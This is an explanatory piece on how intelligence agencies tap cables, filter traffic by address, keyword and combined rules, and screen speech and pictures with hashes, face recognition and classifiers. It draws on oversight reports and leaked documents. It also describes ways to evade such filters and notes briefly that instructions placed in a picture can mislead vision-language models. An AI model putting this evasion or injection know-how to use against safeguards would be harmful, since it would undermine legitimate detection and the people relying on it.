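# How intelligence agencies screen messages and pictures automatically and choose whom to monitor

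## How agencies intercept and filter communications

Signals intelligence is information that governments gather from electronic signals, including phone calls, emails, web traffic, radio, and the emissions of foreign radars and weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers it for the United States, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) for Britain, and the Federal Intelligence Service (BND) for Germany. Ministers and officials choose the subjects, such as a terrorist group or another country's nuclear programme, and the agencies search communications for relevant information. Computers do nearly all of the searching, and in the systems described below, an analyst reads a message only after software has selected it.

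Agencies intercept communications in two ways. Targeted surveillance is continuing collection aimed at a particular person, organisation or account. Bulk interception collects or scans a whole flow of communications, most of it from people under no suspicion, to find the few items of interest. The argument for bulk interception begins with the fact that an agency can target only suspects it already knows about. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament held an inquiry after Edward Snowden leaked intelligence documents in 2013. Its report, *Privacy and Security* (2015), explains that police and the public supply leads within Britain, but GCHQ has far fewer such sources abroad, so it uses interception there to discover threats as well as to investigate known ones.

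### What travels on a cable

Content is what a communication says or shows. Metadata is data about the communication, such as who contacted whom, when, from where and for how long. US authorities treat an email's addresses and sending time as metadata but its subject line as content, although all of these are in the same header.

Metadata can reveal a good deal even without the content of a communication. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a study by the US National Academies for the office that oversees American intelligence, illustrates this with six made-up phone records. In one, somebody calls a number at 10:10 p.m., and a directory lists that number as a pizza shop. In two others, one phone calls a second for just under four minutes, and the second phone calls a third nineteen seconds after that call ends, perhaps because somebody was relaying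 a message.

Most internet traffic crosses the world in fibre-optic cables. Each cable carries many channels of data, called bearers, which operators usually separate by sending light of different frequencies down the same fibre. GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament that one transatlantic cable carried 47 bearers on eight fibres, with each bearer carrying 10 gigabits a second. Roughly 100,000 bearers connected the global internet at the time. GCHQ could reach a small percentage of them and tapped only a fraction of those at once, because processing the data cost too much. It chose between bearers partly by sampling each for a few seconds or minutes to see what it carried. The published report redacts the actual percentages, so outsiders can't verify how small they were.

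A bearer mixes the traffic of many people. With an old landline, an investigator could go to the telephone exchange and listen to one subscriber's wire. A modern cable almost never has a point where only the suspect's messages pass, as the National Research Council explained, so a machine has to inspect everything that goes by and discard most of it. The NSA had raised the legal side of this in its "Transition 2001" report, which warned the incoming Bush administration that internet interception mixes "protected" messages with targeted ones. Richelson (2000) highlighted the warning in *The National Security Agency Declassified*, a collection updated in 2005.

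### One email, step by step

In the council study's simplified model, an agency obtains a signal, extracts items from it, filters them and stores what remains. Analysts then query the store, study the results and send reports to the people who need them. An invented email shows what each step does to a message.

Marta buys equipment for a dairy in Porto. She emails a supplier in Istanbul with the subject line "Pump order" and asks the price of twelve pumps. The supplier also sells to a company that an agency suspects of equipping a weapons programme, so the agency has put the supplier's address on its list. Marta does not know this, and nobody suspects her of anything. In the same minute, she emails her sister about a birthday. Both messages cross a bearer that the agency has tapped, and neither is encrypted.

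In the first stage, extraction, equipment converts the signal into a digital stream, and software works through the layers of internet protocol to reassemble the packets into two emails. The system then holds both messages in full, including addresses, subject lines and text, but no person has seen them. In the council's model, the system keeps data at this stage for minutes to hours, and only for technical reasons.

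The filter then tests each email against instructions that the council calls discriminants and most agencies call selectors or search terms. A selector may be an address, a country code, a type of device or a word in the text, but it has to be simple enough for software to apply as fast as the traffic arrives. If the agency sets no selector, the system keeps everything it has extracted. The supplier's address is one of the selectors, so Marta's order becomes a match, which is an item that the software has picked out before anybody has looked at it. The birthday email matches nothing, so the software deletes it.

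The system deletes at least the content of messages that don't match. GCHQ ran a system of this kind on all the bearers it tapped, and the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament reported that everything without a match was automatically discarded. In a footnote, the committee added that GCHQ also collects all the communications data (the British legal term for metadata) "associated with these communications" before extracting the most useful part. It is unclear whether "these" refers only to the matches or also to the discarded messages. If it includes the discarded ones, GCHQ could still hold a record that Marta wrote to her sister after deleting the message.

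The agency then stores the pump order in a government database, and the National Research Council would say that collection happens at this point. By that definition, the agency has collected the pump order but not the birthday email, although its computer briefly held both. The council acknowledged that the NSA's own definition differs in some respects and that even people within the US intelligence agencies disagree about the word. An official who denies "collecting" someone's messages may therefore be telling the truth but using the word differently from most listeners. Marta's order is also an example of incidental collection, because she was not a target herself but was in contact with one.

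Weeks later, an analyst queries the database, searching the communications already stored there. In counterterrorism work, the query usually starts from a "seed", an identifier such as a phone number or email address that the agency has tied to a possible threat, and the analyst looks for people in contact with it. If this analyst searches for people who have written to the supplier, Marta's address appears in the results, though perhaps nobody has read her email yet. GCHQ said that one of its systems shows results in a table, much like a web search engine, and the analyst decides which ones to open.

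Examination begins when the analyst opens the pump order, which no person has read until then. The analyst sees that it concerns a dairy and twelve pumps, and moves on. Most stored items are never opened. Even when GCHQ matched traffic against the identifiers of known targets, its analysts left the vast majority of matches unopened because there were too many. The parliamentary committee called the figure "striking" but had to redact it. American agencies told the council in briefings that most of the data they collect incidentally about Americans goes unexamined, because queries for foreign intelligence do not return it. Both accounts come from the agencies themselves, though the British committee had access to classified evidence.

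The emailed pump order stays in the database after the analyst opens it, until a retention limit expires. GCHQ's limits are also redacted. If the email had contained something useful, the analyst could have copied it into a working file and written a report. Under US rules, such a report normally hides the identity of any American until a reader asks for the name and gives a valid reason.

GCHQ had another major system, operating on a smaller set of bearers, that did not depend on having a target's address. Selection rules discarded most of the traffic and kept the rest. Computers then searched what was kept using combinations of criteria, and analysts could open only the items those searches listed. Marta's email could enter a store like this because it fitted a rule, even if neither the sender nor the recipient was a suspect.

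### When collection counts as bulk

People who argue about bulk interception often disagree about what counts as bulk. Presidential Policy Directive 28, which President Obama issued in January 2014, defines bulk collection as the collection of large quantities of data "acquired without the use of discriminants", and implies that everything else is targeted. The National Research Council found that this definition conflicts with the ordinary meaning of the words. Collection using the single term "Syria" would be targeted, even if it gathered data on vast numbers of people of no interest, while recording a line carrying one suspect's traffic, with no search term, would be bulk collection.

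The council proposed classifying collection by what ends up in the database. Collection is bulk if a significant portion of the stored data has nothing to do with current targets, and targeted otherwise. This definition handles both awkward cases, but its boundary is not sharp, as the council admitted, because nobody can say exactly what share is "significant".

The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee rejected the claim that GCHQ had blanket coverage of the internet, and described the agency's matching of known targets' identifiers as "nevertheless targeted". It still used the word "bulk" because, before any filtering, the tapped bearers carried an extremely large volume of communications belonging to an extremely large number of people.

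Marta's order shows how much these definitions differ. Under the presidential directive, the collection was targeted because the agency used a search term. The council would probably agree, because the agency stored only mail to and from one supplier. In Britain the same operation would count as bulk interception, because the system scanned everyone's messages on the bearer to find hers. An agency and its critics can therefore disagree about whether it collects in bulk even when they all have the facts right. The American definitions are of little use to someone who objects to the scanning itself, but the council's is the better guide to how many uninvolved people an analyst could later find in the database.

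According to the National Research Council, agencies keep data about uninvolved people because nobody can tell in advance who will turn out to matter. If police find a phone number after a bombing, a filter can catch that number's calls from then on, but only data already collected can show whom it called the month before. The council concluded that no software technique fully replaces bulk collection for such questions about the past. It took no position on whether the answers are worth the loss of privacy.

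### From telegrams to keyword computers

Intelligence agencies scanned entire streams of messages before the internet existed. From August 1945 to May 1975, the NSA and its military predecessors obtained copies of international telegrams from three American companies in an operation codenamed SHAMROCK. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a report by the US Senate inquiry known as the Church Committee, traces how technology changed the operation. At first people sorted microfilm and paper tape by hand, and several witnesses said there were probably too many telegrams to select by content. The companies then began moving to magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could sort one company's telegrams electronically against its selection criteria. The stated purpose had been to obtain the enciphered telegrams of certain foreign targets, but two of the companies handed over virtually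 all their international traffic. In the last two or three years of the operation, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

The selection criteria included "watch lists" of words, phrases and names. Most of the names were foreign, but in 1967 the Army asked for evidence that foreign governments were influencing American peace and Black Power groups. Over the next six years, agencies put about 1,200 American names on the list for civil disturbances, about 950 of them from the FBI. The NSA formalised the programme in 1969 under the codename MINARET. It sent out about 2,000 reports, and the Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control. A separate drugs list held 450 American names. It began because narcotics investigators wanted to hear calls to South America from public phone booths in New York but concluded that they could not legally tap the booths.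 The NSA monitored the international link instead, which gave it access to calls from cities all over the United States.

Allen (1975), then the NSA's director, publicly acknowledged the "watch list activity" in testimony to the Senate committee. The agency's internal history later recorded that some officials thought it "disreputable if not outright illegal". That phrase became widely known when the National Security Archive (2013) published newly declassified passages, which also named Martin Luther King, Muhammad Ali and Senator Frank Church among the targets. The names should be treated with some caution because, according to the History News Network's *The National Security Agency's own history of tracking of U.S. Citizens*, the internal history had conflated the watch list with a different NSA practice involving American citizens.

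The evidence for ECHELON is more uneven. Journalists used this name for a network in which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand intercepted satellite communications and ran them through "Dictionary" computers holding each partner's search words. Schmid (2001) assessed the claims for the European Parliament in *Report on the existence of a global system for the interception*. British and New Zealand government publications had confirmed the intelligence partnership, and declassified American documents mentioned an "ECHELON site" in West Virginia without explaining what happened there. The account of the Dictionary computers came from the writers Duncan Campbell and Nicky Hager; Hager had interviewed more than 50 people. The European Parliament's summary of the inquiry, *Echelon interception system*, states that formal proof was lacking but that the network's existence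 was "no longer in doubt", and that its capabilities were well short of what some of the media had assumed. The Parliament adopted the resolution on ECHELON by 367 votes to 154.

The BND had already publicly described its own keyword filtering. Schmid reported that about 10 million international communications went to or from Germany on an average day in 2000. Some 800,000 of them travelled by satellite, and the BND ran about 75,000 through a search engine that checked fax and telex messages for authorised terms. Schmid thought limited capacity, rather than the law, kept that number low. The BND's account is official evidence that an intelligence agency used the technique journalists attributed to the Dictionary computers, but the claim that the partners shared word lists rests on the journalists' reporting.

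### What encryption changes

Marta's email was unencrypted when it reached the filter, but mail services and websites now routinely encrypt what they send one another, scrambling it so that only somebody with the right key can read it. A filter on the cable may then detect that a server in Portugal exchanged data with a server in Turkey, when, and how much. It cannot read the supplier's address, the subject line or the word "pump", so it cannot match the email against a list of addresses or words.

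Encryption leaves some metadata readable because the network needs it to deliver the traffic. This gives agencies a reason to rely more on metadata, which was already valuable to them. The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament was surprised to learn that GCHQ drew the main value of bulk interception from information associated with communications, rather than from reading what people wrote. However, some of that information was derived from content, so encryption hides it too.

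To read a message's content, an agency has to obtain the message where it is readable. Many email providers hold the keys to their customers' mail, so an agency with the legal power can order a provider to hand over an account. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys. The agency then has to get the message from one of those devices, before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. Both methods suit targeted surveillance better than finding new targets, since an agency generally has to know which account or phone it wants. The exception would be software that checks everybody's messages on their own phones before encryption, an idea that governments and companies have pursued mainly for pictures.

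## Searching by address, keyword and combined rule

A strong selector is a search term that identifies one account or device, such as an email address, a phone number or a handset's serial number. A content search term describes a subject and may be a word, a phrase or the name of a chemical. Agencies also write combined rules that join several conditions, and the software picks out only the traffic that meets the whole rule.

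Marta's email about the twelve pumps matched a strong selector because the agency had listed the Istanbul supplier's address. It would have matched whatever she had written. A search for the word "pump" would also have found her email, along with messages about bicycle pumps, petrol prices and breastfeeding. Analysts looking for the buyers behind a uranium enrichment plant might instead write a rule that requires an email to contain the phrase "vacuum pump", have a technical drawing attached, and have a sender or recipient in Iran. Marta's email meets none of these conditions, so the software would delete it.

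The real buyer could still evade all three searches. If he opens a new account and writes to a different supplier, the address list won't find his messages. If he calls the pumps "the units", the keyword won't find them either. The combined rule fails if he leaves out any one of its elements, for example by sending the drawing separately.

### Why agencies search mostly by address

GCHQ uses different systems to search by address and by combined rule. One system compares the traffic on every bearer GCHQ taps, in near real time, with a list of "simple selectors", the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's term for specific identifiers that relate to a target. The committee had to redact the number of selectors and the number of targets. In a footnote, it named the category that almost all the selectors relate to and another that GCHQ searches for in small numbers, but both names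 are blacked out in the published version.

The other system applies selection rules and then searches the communications they keep. It can use criteria with, for example, three or four elements. GCHQ runs it only on the bearers most likely to carry something of interest. The published examples of its selection rules read "include", "include" and "discard communications", each followed by asterisks. Some searches are automatic, and analysts write others for a particular purpose. According to the committee, combining criteria makes false positives considerably less likely, though it published no error rate. This system is closer to what most people understand by bulk interception, and it fits the committee's finding that GCHQ used bulk interception mainly to look for patterns and characteristics that point to a threat.

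Germany has published the kind of figures that Britain redacted. In its judgment on the BND's foreign surveillance, the German Federal Constitutional Court (2020) recorded the government's estimate that about 90% of the agency's selectors were "formal" search terms, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The rest described topics. Before each term was used, a unit inside the BND checked whether it was lawful, plausible and within the agency's mandate.

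Although 90% of the search terms were addresses, by the government's account only about 5% of the terms served to gather information on individuals with a view to taking measures against them. For the rest, the BND only sometimes knew who was behind an address, and it was not trying to learn about that person's conduct. An address on the list might belong to a foreign ministry or a shipping company. The percentages count search terms rather than matches, and one common word can bring in more messages than a thousand addresses. The search terms applied only to content. The BND stored all the metadata that remained after it had tried to filter out the communications of Germans and people in Germany.

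Addresses are precise and quick to search for. The NSA's leaked *Guide to using Contexts in XKS Fingerprints* (2015), a manual for the agency's XKEYSCORE system, explains that the software can extract an address and look it up in a table of targets, whereas finding a keyword means scanning the whole text, which takes longer and puts more load on the equipment. This probably helps explain why GCHQ runs address matching on all its tapped bearers and complex searches on only some, but the committee's explanation is redacted. The same address can also appear in traffic in several encoded forms. XKEYSCORE could generate these variants automatically, but the manual warns that doing so for too many targets would slow the system.

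### Why single words bring back junk

In slides from April 2010, which The Intercept published as *XKS Tech Extractor 2010* (2015), NSA trainers told analysts that keyword search "tends to bring back a lot of junk". They blamed search engines designed for telex, where nearly everything sent was a message that somebody had written. Internet traffic also contains web pages, computer code and encoded attachments. An analyst who searches for "bomb" and "chemical" wants people's messages about chemical bombs, but also gets every news story and blog post that contains both words.

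Some irrelevant results appeared because the software, by default, matched search terms inside longer words. A search for the poison "ricin" also found "pricing", for example. Analysts could prevent this by requiring a whole-word match.

Matches on the wrong meaning are harder to prevent. The NSA manual lists "How do I avoid jihad" among the web searches that a rule for "jihad" would match. Quotation causes similar errors, since a woman who forwards a threat to the police sends the same words as the man who threatened her. A rule for "bomb" also matches slang, such as a message calling a concert "the bomb". Translation can cause worse errors. In Portuguese, *bomba* means both "bomb" and "pump", so if Marta had written to a Portuguese supplier, her order for *doze bombas* (twelve pumps) would have matched a list of Portuguese terms for explosives. It would also have matched an English list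 containing "bomb", because *bombas* contains those letters. Requiring whole words would have kept the English list from matching her order, but the list would also have missed a Portuguese bomb-maker who wrote *bombas*.

Names and words from other alphabets have no single spelling in Latin letters. NSA staff wrote "mojahadeen", "mojahedeen" and "mojaheden" in the manual and in another set of slides. A filter that compares characters treats these as three unrelated words unless somebody lists all three spellings.

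People can evade a keyword filter by using code words. If plotters call a bomb "the cake", a list of explosives will miss the reference, and adding "cake" to the list would bring in innocent messages about birthdays. The people the agency most wants to find have the most reason to avoid obvious words, so a keyword list works better against careless people than careful ones. Language models can search by meaning, but the keyword systems in these documents compared strings of characters.

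### How XKEYSCORE combines conditions

The NSA built XKEYSCORE to make content searches useful. The Intercept (2015) analysed leaked documents dating up to 2013 and reported that in 2009 the system had servers at more than 100 sites, some of which received over 20 terabytes of data a day. Software at each site tested incoming traffic against a library of rules and recorded the matches. Rules called appIDs identified the type of traffic, such as a Yahoo login. Rules called fingerprints tagged features of the traffic, such as Arabic language settings or a particular encryption program. A stream of traffic could have only one appID but any number of fingerprints. By May 2010 the library held almost 10,000 appIDs and fingerprints.

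Tagging mattered because XKEYSCORE kept traffic that did not match any target. According to the NSA slides *X-KEYSCORE as a SIGDEV tool* (2009), collection sites typically selected less than 5% of the internet data they processed and forwarded it to a database called PINWALE. They used to drop the rest, but XKEYSCORE stored it temporarily and let analysts search it, so a person whose address was not on any list could still appear in the results.

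The manual works through an example in which an analyst wants to find people in Kabul who search the web for "jihad". Entering the bare word in CADENCE, an older keyword system, would have returned news pages and blogs in useless quantities. The NSA's *Introduction to Context Sensitive Scanning with X-KEYSCORE Fingerprints* (2010) gives the rule in a form that is easy to read:

`from_city('kabul') and web_search('jihad')`

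To apply the second half, the software recognises when somebody is using a search engine, extracts the words typed into the search box and scans only those. For the first half, it looks up where the sender's internet address appears to be, and it tags the traffic if both conditions hold. The NSA called places such as the search box "contexts", and analysts could choose from more than 70, including email bodies, chat messages, document titles and file names. Restricting the scan to the search box deals with the news problem, because "jihad" then counts only when somebody types it into a search engine.

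A longer example in the slides is a rule for finding emails about arms deals. The body of the email has to mention a weapon, such as a grenade or an AK 47, a minister of defence, and something from one of three lists: countries such as Somalia and Liberia, countries where brokers operate, and ports. An arms dealer's email might well match, but so might an email from a reporter asking a ministry about rifles in Sudan, because she has to mention the same things. The trainers offered this rule as an illustration, and the slides do not show that anyone used it.

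Combining conditions also had a legal purpose. The trainers warned that an analyst who searched only for the tag marking iPhone traffic would break American surveillance rules and "HRA", presumably Britain's Human Rights Act. They accepted the same tag in a narrower query, such as one for an iPhone user who connects through an Iranian proxy server and opens a Mail.ru account.

Mojahedeen Secrets, an encryption program popular among supporters of al-Qaeda, put a recognisable line at the top of each scrambled message, which a simple rule could find. The trainers reported that by 2010 many terrorism targets had become "smart enough" to delete that line before sending. The NSA responded with a small program that tested the structure of the scrambled text itself.

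These documents are good evidence of how the rules worked but not of how well they worked, because the people who wrote the training slides were promoting the tool and gave no figures for correct matches. An American oversight body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, completed a study of XKEYSCORE in December 2020. The journalist Charlie Savage (2024), in *PCLOB Releases Its (Very Redacted) XKEYSCORE Study*, reports that one of the board's members, Travis LeBlanc, issued a lengthy statement attacking the study. The released version is so heavily redacted that outsiders have little basis for judging who was right.

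### What an added condition gains and loses

Adding a condition to a rule with "and" can only remove matches. Removing irrelevant matches raises precision, the share of matches that are correct. But the condition may also remove items the analyst wanted, which lowers recall, the share of the sought items that the system finds. Adding a condition with "or" can only add matches, so it can raise recall but may lower precision.

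The Kabul rule excludes news pages and everybody searching from Kansas, but it still catches a student in Kabul who is writing an essay. It also misses a recruiter in Kabul who connects through a server in Frankfurt, because the software places him in Germany. Locating people by internet address is imperfect even by country, and cities are harder. The German government told the Federal Constitutional Court that the BND's filter assigned addresses to the right country with 98% certainty.

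Small choices in a rule can have the same effect. The list of ports in the arms example includes "dar es salam", so an email with the usual spelling, Dar es Salaam, would not match that term. For web searches, the NSA dealt with this by reading the search engine's spelling correction along with what the user had typed, but private emails come with no such correction.

Complex rules also make it harder for analysts to check whether a match is a mistake. An earlier XKEYSCORE tool, the Tech Extractor, searched only the text of emails, chats and documents, but it showed analysts which word had produced each match. With a fingerprint, analysts learned only that the traffic had satisfied the full rule, according to training slides published by The Intercept.

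A precise rule can also describe something that many innocent people do. German journalists reported in 2014 that they had obtained XKEYSCORE source code, and that the NSA marked the internet addresses of people who merely searched the web for certain privacy tools. Reason's *Value Online Privacy?* relayed their findings in English. If the report is right, the software may have applied the rule with few mistakes, but the rule was poorly chosen because journalists, lawyers and people who dislike being tracked use the same tools as terrorists.

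### Messages that only mention an address

A strong selector can also work as a content search term. Suppose Marta tells a colleague to try the supplier in Istanbul and includes its email address. The supplier neither sends nor receives her message, but its address is in the text. The BND's formal search terms picked out messages like this. The NSA also collected them, a practice that became known as "about" collection.

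The NSA did this under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allowed it to collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. "About" collection took place "upstream", on the internet's main links rather than at email providers. The law barred the agency from intentionally acquiring messages it knew were between people inside the United States. But in 2011 the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme in secret, that the equipment collected "transactions", groups of data packets that a device on the internet handles together, rather than individual emails.

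One transaction may contain several messages. Savage explains that if any of them contained a target's address, the NSA received a copy of them all. Its equipment generally could not distinguish a bundle of messages from a single message or separate the relevant part, so the agency also collected unrelated emails between Americans.

Because of how email is routed, the NSA also collected some entirely domestic emails that mentioned a target's address. An email between two people in the United States travels in several legs and can cross a foreign country on the way. The header for each leg shows only the internet addresses at the two ends of that leg, so a filter can classify a domestic email as international.

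The court wanted to know how often this happened, so NSA staff examined by hand a random sample of 50,440 of the more than 13.25 million transactions collected in the first half of 2011. They found 5,081 bundles, ten of which held at least one wholly domestic message. The NSA calculated from this that it had collected between 996 and 4,965 bundles with wholly domestic messages in those six months, which the court put at roughly 2,000 to 10,000 a year.

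The NSA gave no estimate for transactions that held only one message, but it said the proportion of domestic messages should be no higher there than among the bundles. The court therefore applied the rate for bundles, ten in 5,081 or 0.197%, to roughly 11.9 million single messages. This gave about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year. That figure is a ceiling based on the NSA's assumption and only ten bundles, and the true number could be well below it. But the NSA could not determine whether another 224 bundles contained domestic messages, and the court was unwilling to assume that none did.

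The court accepted that upstream collection was "uniquely capable" of obtaining certain valuable communications. For instance, an email that passes on a suspect's new address may be the only clue that the address exists. But the court ruled the NSA's handling of the bundles unlawful, and from 31 October 2011 the agency had to restrict access to the transactions most likely to contain domestic messages. The court later recorded that a restricted transaction could enter the NSA's general databases only after a specially trained analyst had determined that it contained no domestic messages.

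The NSA stopped "about" collection in 2017. From 2018 the law barred the practice by default, but the government could restart it with the court's approval after notifying Congress, or without waiting in an emergency. Congress removed those exceptions in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) reports that Section 702 itself expired on 12 June 2026. Other collection under it continues for now because the court had approved a one-year certification in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community.

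### Searching speech

A phone number is a strong selector for calls, as an email address is for email. To search what people say, an agency must first convert speech into a form that a computer can compare with a list of words. Leaked documents indicate that the NSA was doing this by 2006.

Keyword spotting is the older method. The software has a model of how each listed word sounds and another model for all other speech, and it tests which fits better at each point in the recording. If an analyst adds a word later, the software has to process the recordings again.

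Automatic transcription lets analysts search phone calls by keyword. The software cuts the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second, estimates which speech sounds each slice contains, and works out the most likely sequence of words. It stores the text with the time of each word, so an analyst can search months of old calls for a name that meant nothing to the agency at the time. A combined rule can also use words from the transcript, for example a particular word together with a country code and a language.

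Searching call transcripts by keyword has all the problems of searching written text, plus errors in transcription. If Marta phones in her order for pumps over a bad line, the software may write "bumps". It is also more likely to produce common words than rare ones, so it may replace the name of a small company or village, which is often what an analyst is searching for, with an ordinary phrase that sounds similar. Some systems also keep the less likely readings, each with a score. An analyst who accepts low scores will find more of the calls that mention pumps, but will also get more false matches.

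Accuracy also depends on the language, because developers train these systems on recordings that people have transcribed, which are scarce for many languages. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, funded work on keyword search in speech through its Babel programme. In any language, the stored times let an analyst go straight to the right second of a call and hear whether the speaker said the word.

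## Screening pictures

A keyword search finds nothing in a photograph, because the file stores colours and brightness instead of words. An agency can still collect a picture by its sender's address, as it would any attachment. To select pictures by what they show, it needs software that looks for exact copies of a known file, altered copies of a known picture, a particular face, or a kind of scene.

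Suppose Marta's order to the supplier included a photograph of the worn-out vacuum pump that runs the milking machines in her dairy. Whether a filter picks out the photograph depends on which of these techniques the agency uses.

### Exact copies of a file

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With an exact file hash, such as MD5, identical files produce the same code, and changing a single byte produces a completely different one. The filter computes the code of each passing picture and looks it up in a list of codes from known pictures. This is fast, and the list doesn't have to contain the pictures.

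The method finds only copies of files that somebody has already listed. If Marta had attached a photograph from the supplier's catalogue, and the agency had listed that file, the filter would have picked out her email. Her own photograph of the same pump is a new file, so it matches nothing.

Evading an exact hash is easy. For *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab added 24 kilobytes of random data to the end of a picture file, which changed its hash without changing how the picture looked on a screen. Many people evade exact hashes without meaning to, because messaging apps often compress photographs before sending them.

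Two different files almost never share a hash by accident. But MD5, which dates from 1991, has a known weakness that the same researchers used to give harmless pictures the same hashes as politically sensitive ones. A filter that relies on MD5 can't distinguish between them. Newer functions such as SHA-256 have no known weakness of this kind.

### Altered copies of a picture

A perceptual hash is a short code that stays nearly the same when somebody resizes a picture or edits it slightly. In one simple method, the software shrinks the picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares and works out their average brightness. It writes 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest, which gives a code of 64 digits. To compare two pictures, it counts the digits that differ. If the count is no higher than a chosen threshold, the pictures match.

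In an invented example, an agency has listed a photograph from a militant group's recruitment poster, and six altered copies are circulating. Their codes differ from the listed code in 1 digit for a smaller copy, 3 for a brightened one, 8 for one with a caption, 10 for one with a border, 14 for one with trimmed edges, and 33 for a mirror image. The false matches in the table are calculated on the assumption that each of the 64 digits in an unrelated picture's code independently has an even chance of agreeing with the listed code.

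| Digits allowed to differ | Copies found, out of six | False matches per billion unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | almost none |
| 10 | 4 | about 10 |
| 16 | 5 | about 39,000 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 10 finds two more copies but adds ten false matches. Raising it to 16 finds only one more copy and adds tens of thousands of false matches. No sensible threshold finds the mirror image, because two unrelated pictures differ in 32 digits on average. The agency would have to list the mirror image's code separately. Each addition to the list also brings its own false matches. With 10,000 listed pictures and a threshold of 10, a billion unrelated pictures would produce about 100,000 false matches.

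The codes of real photographs probably agree more often than coin tosses would, because many photographs look alike, with a bright sky above dark ground, for example. Technology companies use more refined perceptual hashes, such as PhotoDNA, to find known images of child abuse, but somebody still has to choose how close a match must be. Anyone who can run the hash function can also keep editing a banned picture until it no longer matches, or an innocent picture until it matches a banned one.

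This method would not flag Marta's photograph either, unless it happened to resemble a listed picture, because both kinds of hash compare pictures only with ones that somebody has already found and listed.

### Faces in intercepted pictures

Face recognition can find a known person in a new picture. The software locates each face and rotates and scales it to a standard position and size. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers, called a template. Developers train the network on many people, with several photographs of each, so that two pictures of the same person give similar templates. The software compares the new template with those in a gallery of known faces and returns the closest matches.

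Face recognition may miss a person whose face is blurred, badly lit, covered or turned away. It may also confuse relatives and lookalikes, and the risk grows with the size of the gallery because a larger one contains more lookalikes. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best programs miss the right person in well under 1% of searches when both pictures are posed police portraits. Pictures that an agency intercepts from a cable are often much worse. The surest way to evade the technique is to stay out of photographs, which is hard when friends can take them with their phones.

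GCHQ tried face recognition on webcam chats in a programme called Optic Nerve, which the Guardian disclosed from documents leaked by Snowden. *UK spies intercept webcam pics, nudity* (Satter, 2014) summarised the findings for the Associated Press. In one six-month period in 2008, GCHQ intercepted the video chats of 1.8 million Yahoo users. The system saved a still picture every five minutes.

According to Firstpost, GCHQ took the stills from randomly selected chats to test automatic face recognition, monitor existing targets and discover new ones. Face recognition could find a target who had opened a new account under a false name, which a search for known addresses would miss. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2014) reported in *UK Spy Agency Collected Millions of Webcam Images From Yahoo Users* that analysts could also view pictures of people whose usernames resembled a target's, so they might look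 at a stranger only because of a similar username.

An informal GCHQ study found "undesirable nudity" in between 3% and 11% of the stills. Yahoo said it had known nothing of the programme and that the report, if true, described "a whole new level of violation of our users' privacy". GCHQ declined to discuss Optic Nerve but said all its work was legal, necessary and proportionate. The details therefore rest on leaked documents and the Guardian's reading of them. The press reported no error rate for the face matching, and it is unclear whether GCHQ ever found a new target this way.

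The NSA collected faces on a larger scale. Risen and Poitras (2014), in *N.S.A. Collecting Millions of Faces from Web Images*, used leaked documents from 2011 to show that the agency intercepted "millions of images per day" from emails, text messages, social media and video calls. About 55,000 a day were good enough for face recognition, which is less than 3% if "millions" means at least two million. In 2010, NSA analysts for the first time matched a picture in PINWALE, the agency's database of selected internet traffic, with one in the government's main database of terrorism suspects.

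The documents also show mistakes by the software. When NSA staff searched for a young man with dark hair and a beard, it returned 42 results, and several were obviously wrong, including a middle-aged man. A search with a photograph of Osama bin Laden returned four other bearded men who looked only slightly like him. These are isolated examples from more than a decade ago, and face recognition has improved a great deal since. But the closest matches are still only candidates, because the software can rank the faces in a gallery even if the person in the photograph is not there.

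An NSA spokeswoman told Risen and Poitras that the agency treats pictures as content, so it needs a court's approval to collect Americans' images, as it does to read their emails. An exception could apply when an American sends a picture to a foreign target.

### Scenes, text and places

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories or scores them, usually after learning from examples. Developers might show an image classifier thousands of pictures with rifles and thousands without. The program then gives each new picture a score for "rifle", and the agency chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. A lower minimum finds more rifles but also mistakes more umbrellas for rifles, a trade-off that also applies to the threshold of a perceptual hash.

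A vision-language model can do this without a new set of examples for every subject. It divides the picture into small patches, converts them into numbers, and processes those numbers together with a question in ordinary language. An analyst could ask for pictures of a workshop with vacuum pumps and steel pipes. This is the first technique likely to pick out Marta's photograph, and the description would be correct. But the match would be useless to an agency looking for an enrichment plant, because milking parlours also have vacuum pumps and steel pipes.

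Classifiers go wrong when a picture's meaning depends on something outside the frame. A rifle may belong to a soldier, a film actor or a museum. Crude measures also cause errors. GCHQ staff noted, in an Optic Nerve document quoted by the Guardian, that pornography detectors of the time flagged ordinary faces because they measured how much skin a picture showed. Vision-language models use far more information, but they may describe objects that aren't there, and false labels or instructions placed in the picture can mislead them. A person can also defeat a classifier by hiding the object, cropping it out, or making barely noticeable changes that alter the score.

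Software can also extract text from a picture. It finds the areas that look like writing, converts the shapes into letters, and passes the result to a keyword search or a language model. This catches people who photograph a page to avoid keyword filters. But it has all the problems of keyword searches, and it also misreads letters. Errors are more likely with handwriting, unusual fonts and poor light, and people can evade the software by distorting letters so that only a human can read them.

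Agencies can also use software to work out where somebody took a photograph. The file may contain coordinates from the phone, but many services remove them. The software then has to compare clues such as road signs, plants, buildings or the outline of hills with pictures from known places. Risen and Poitras described an NSA document with what looked like holiday photographs of several men beside a small dock. The agency had matched the surroundings to a satellite image of a dock at what it called a militant training facility in Pakistan. Such software has almost no clues to use if the background is a blank wall, and it might identify the wrong country if the picture includes a poster of Paris.

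### How WeChat combined the techniques

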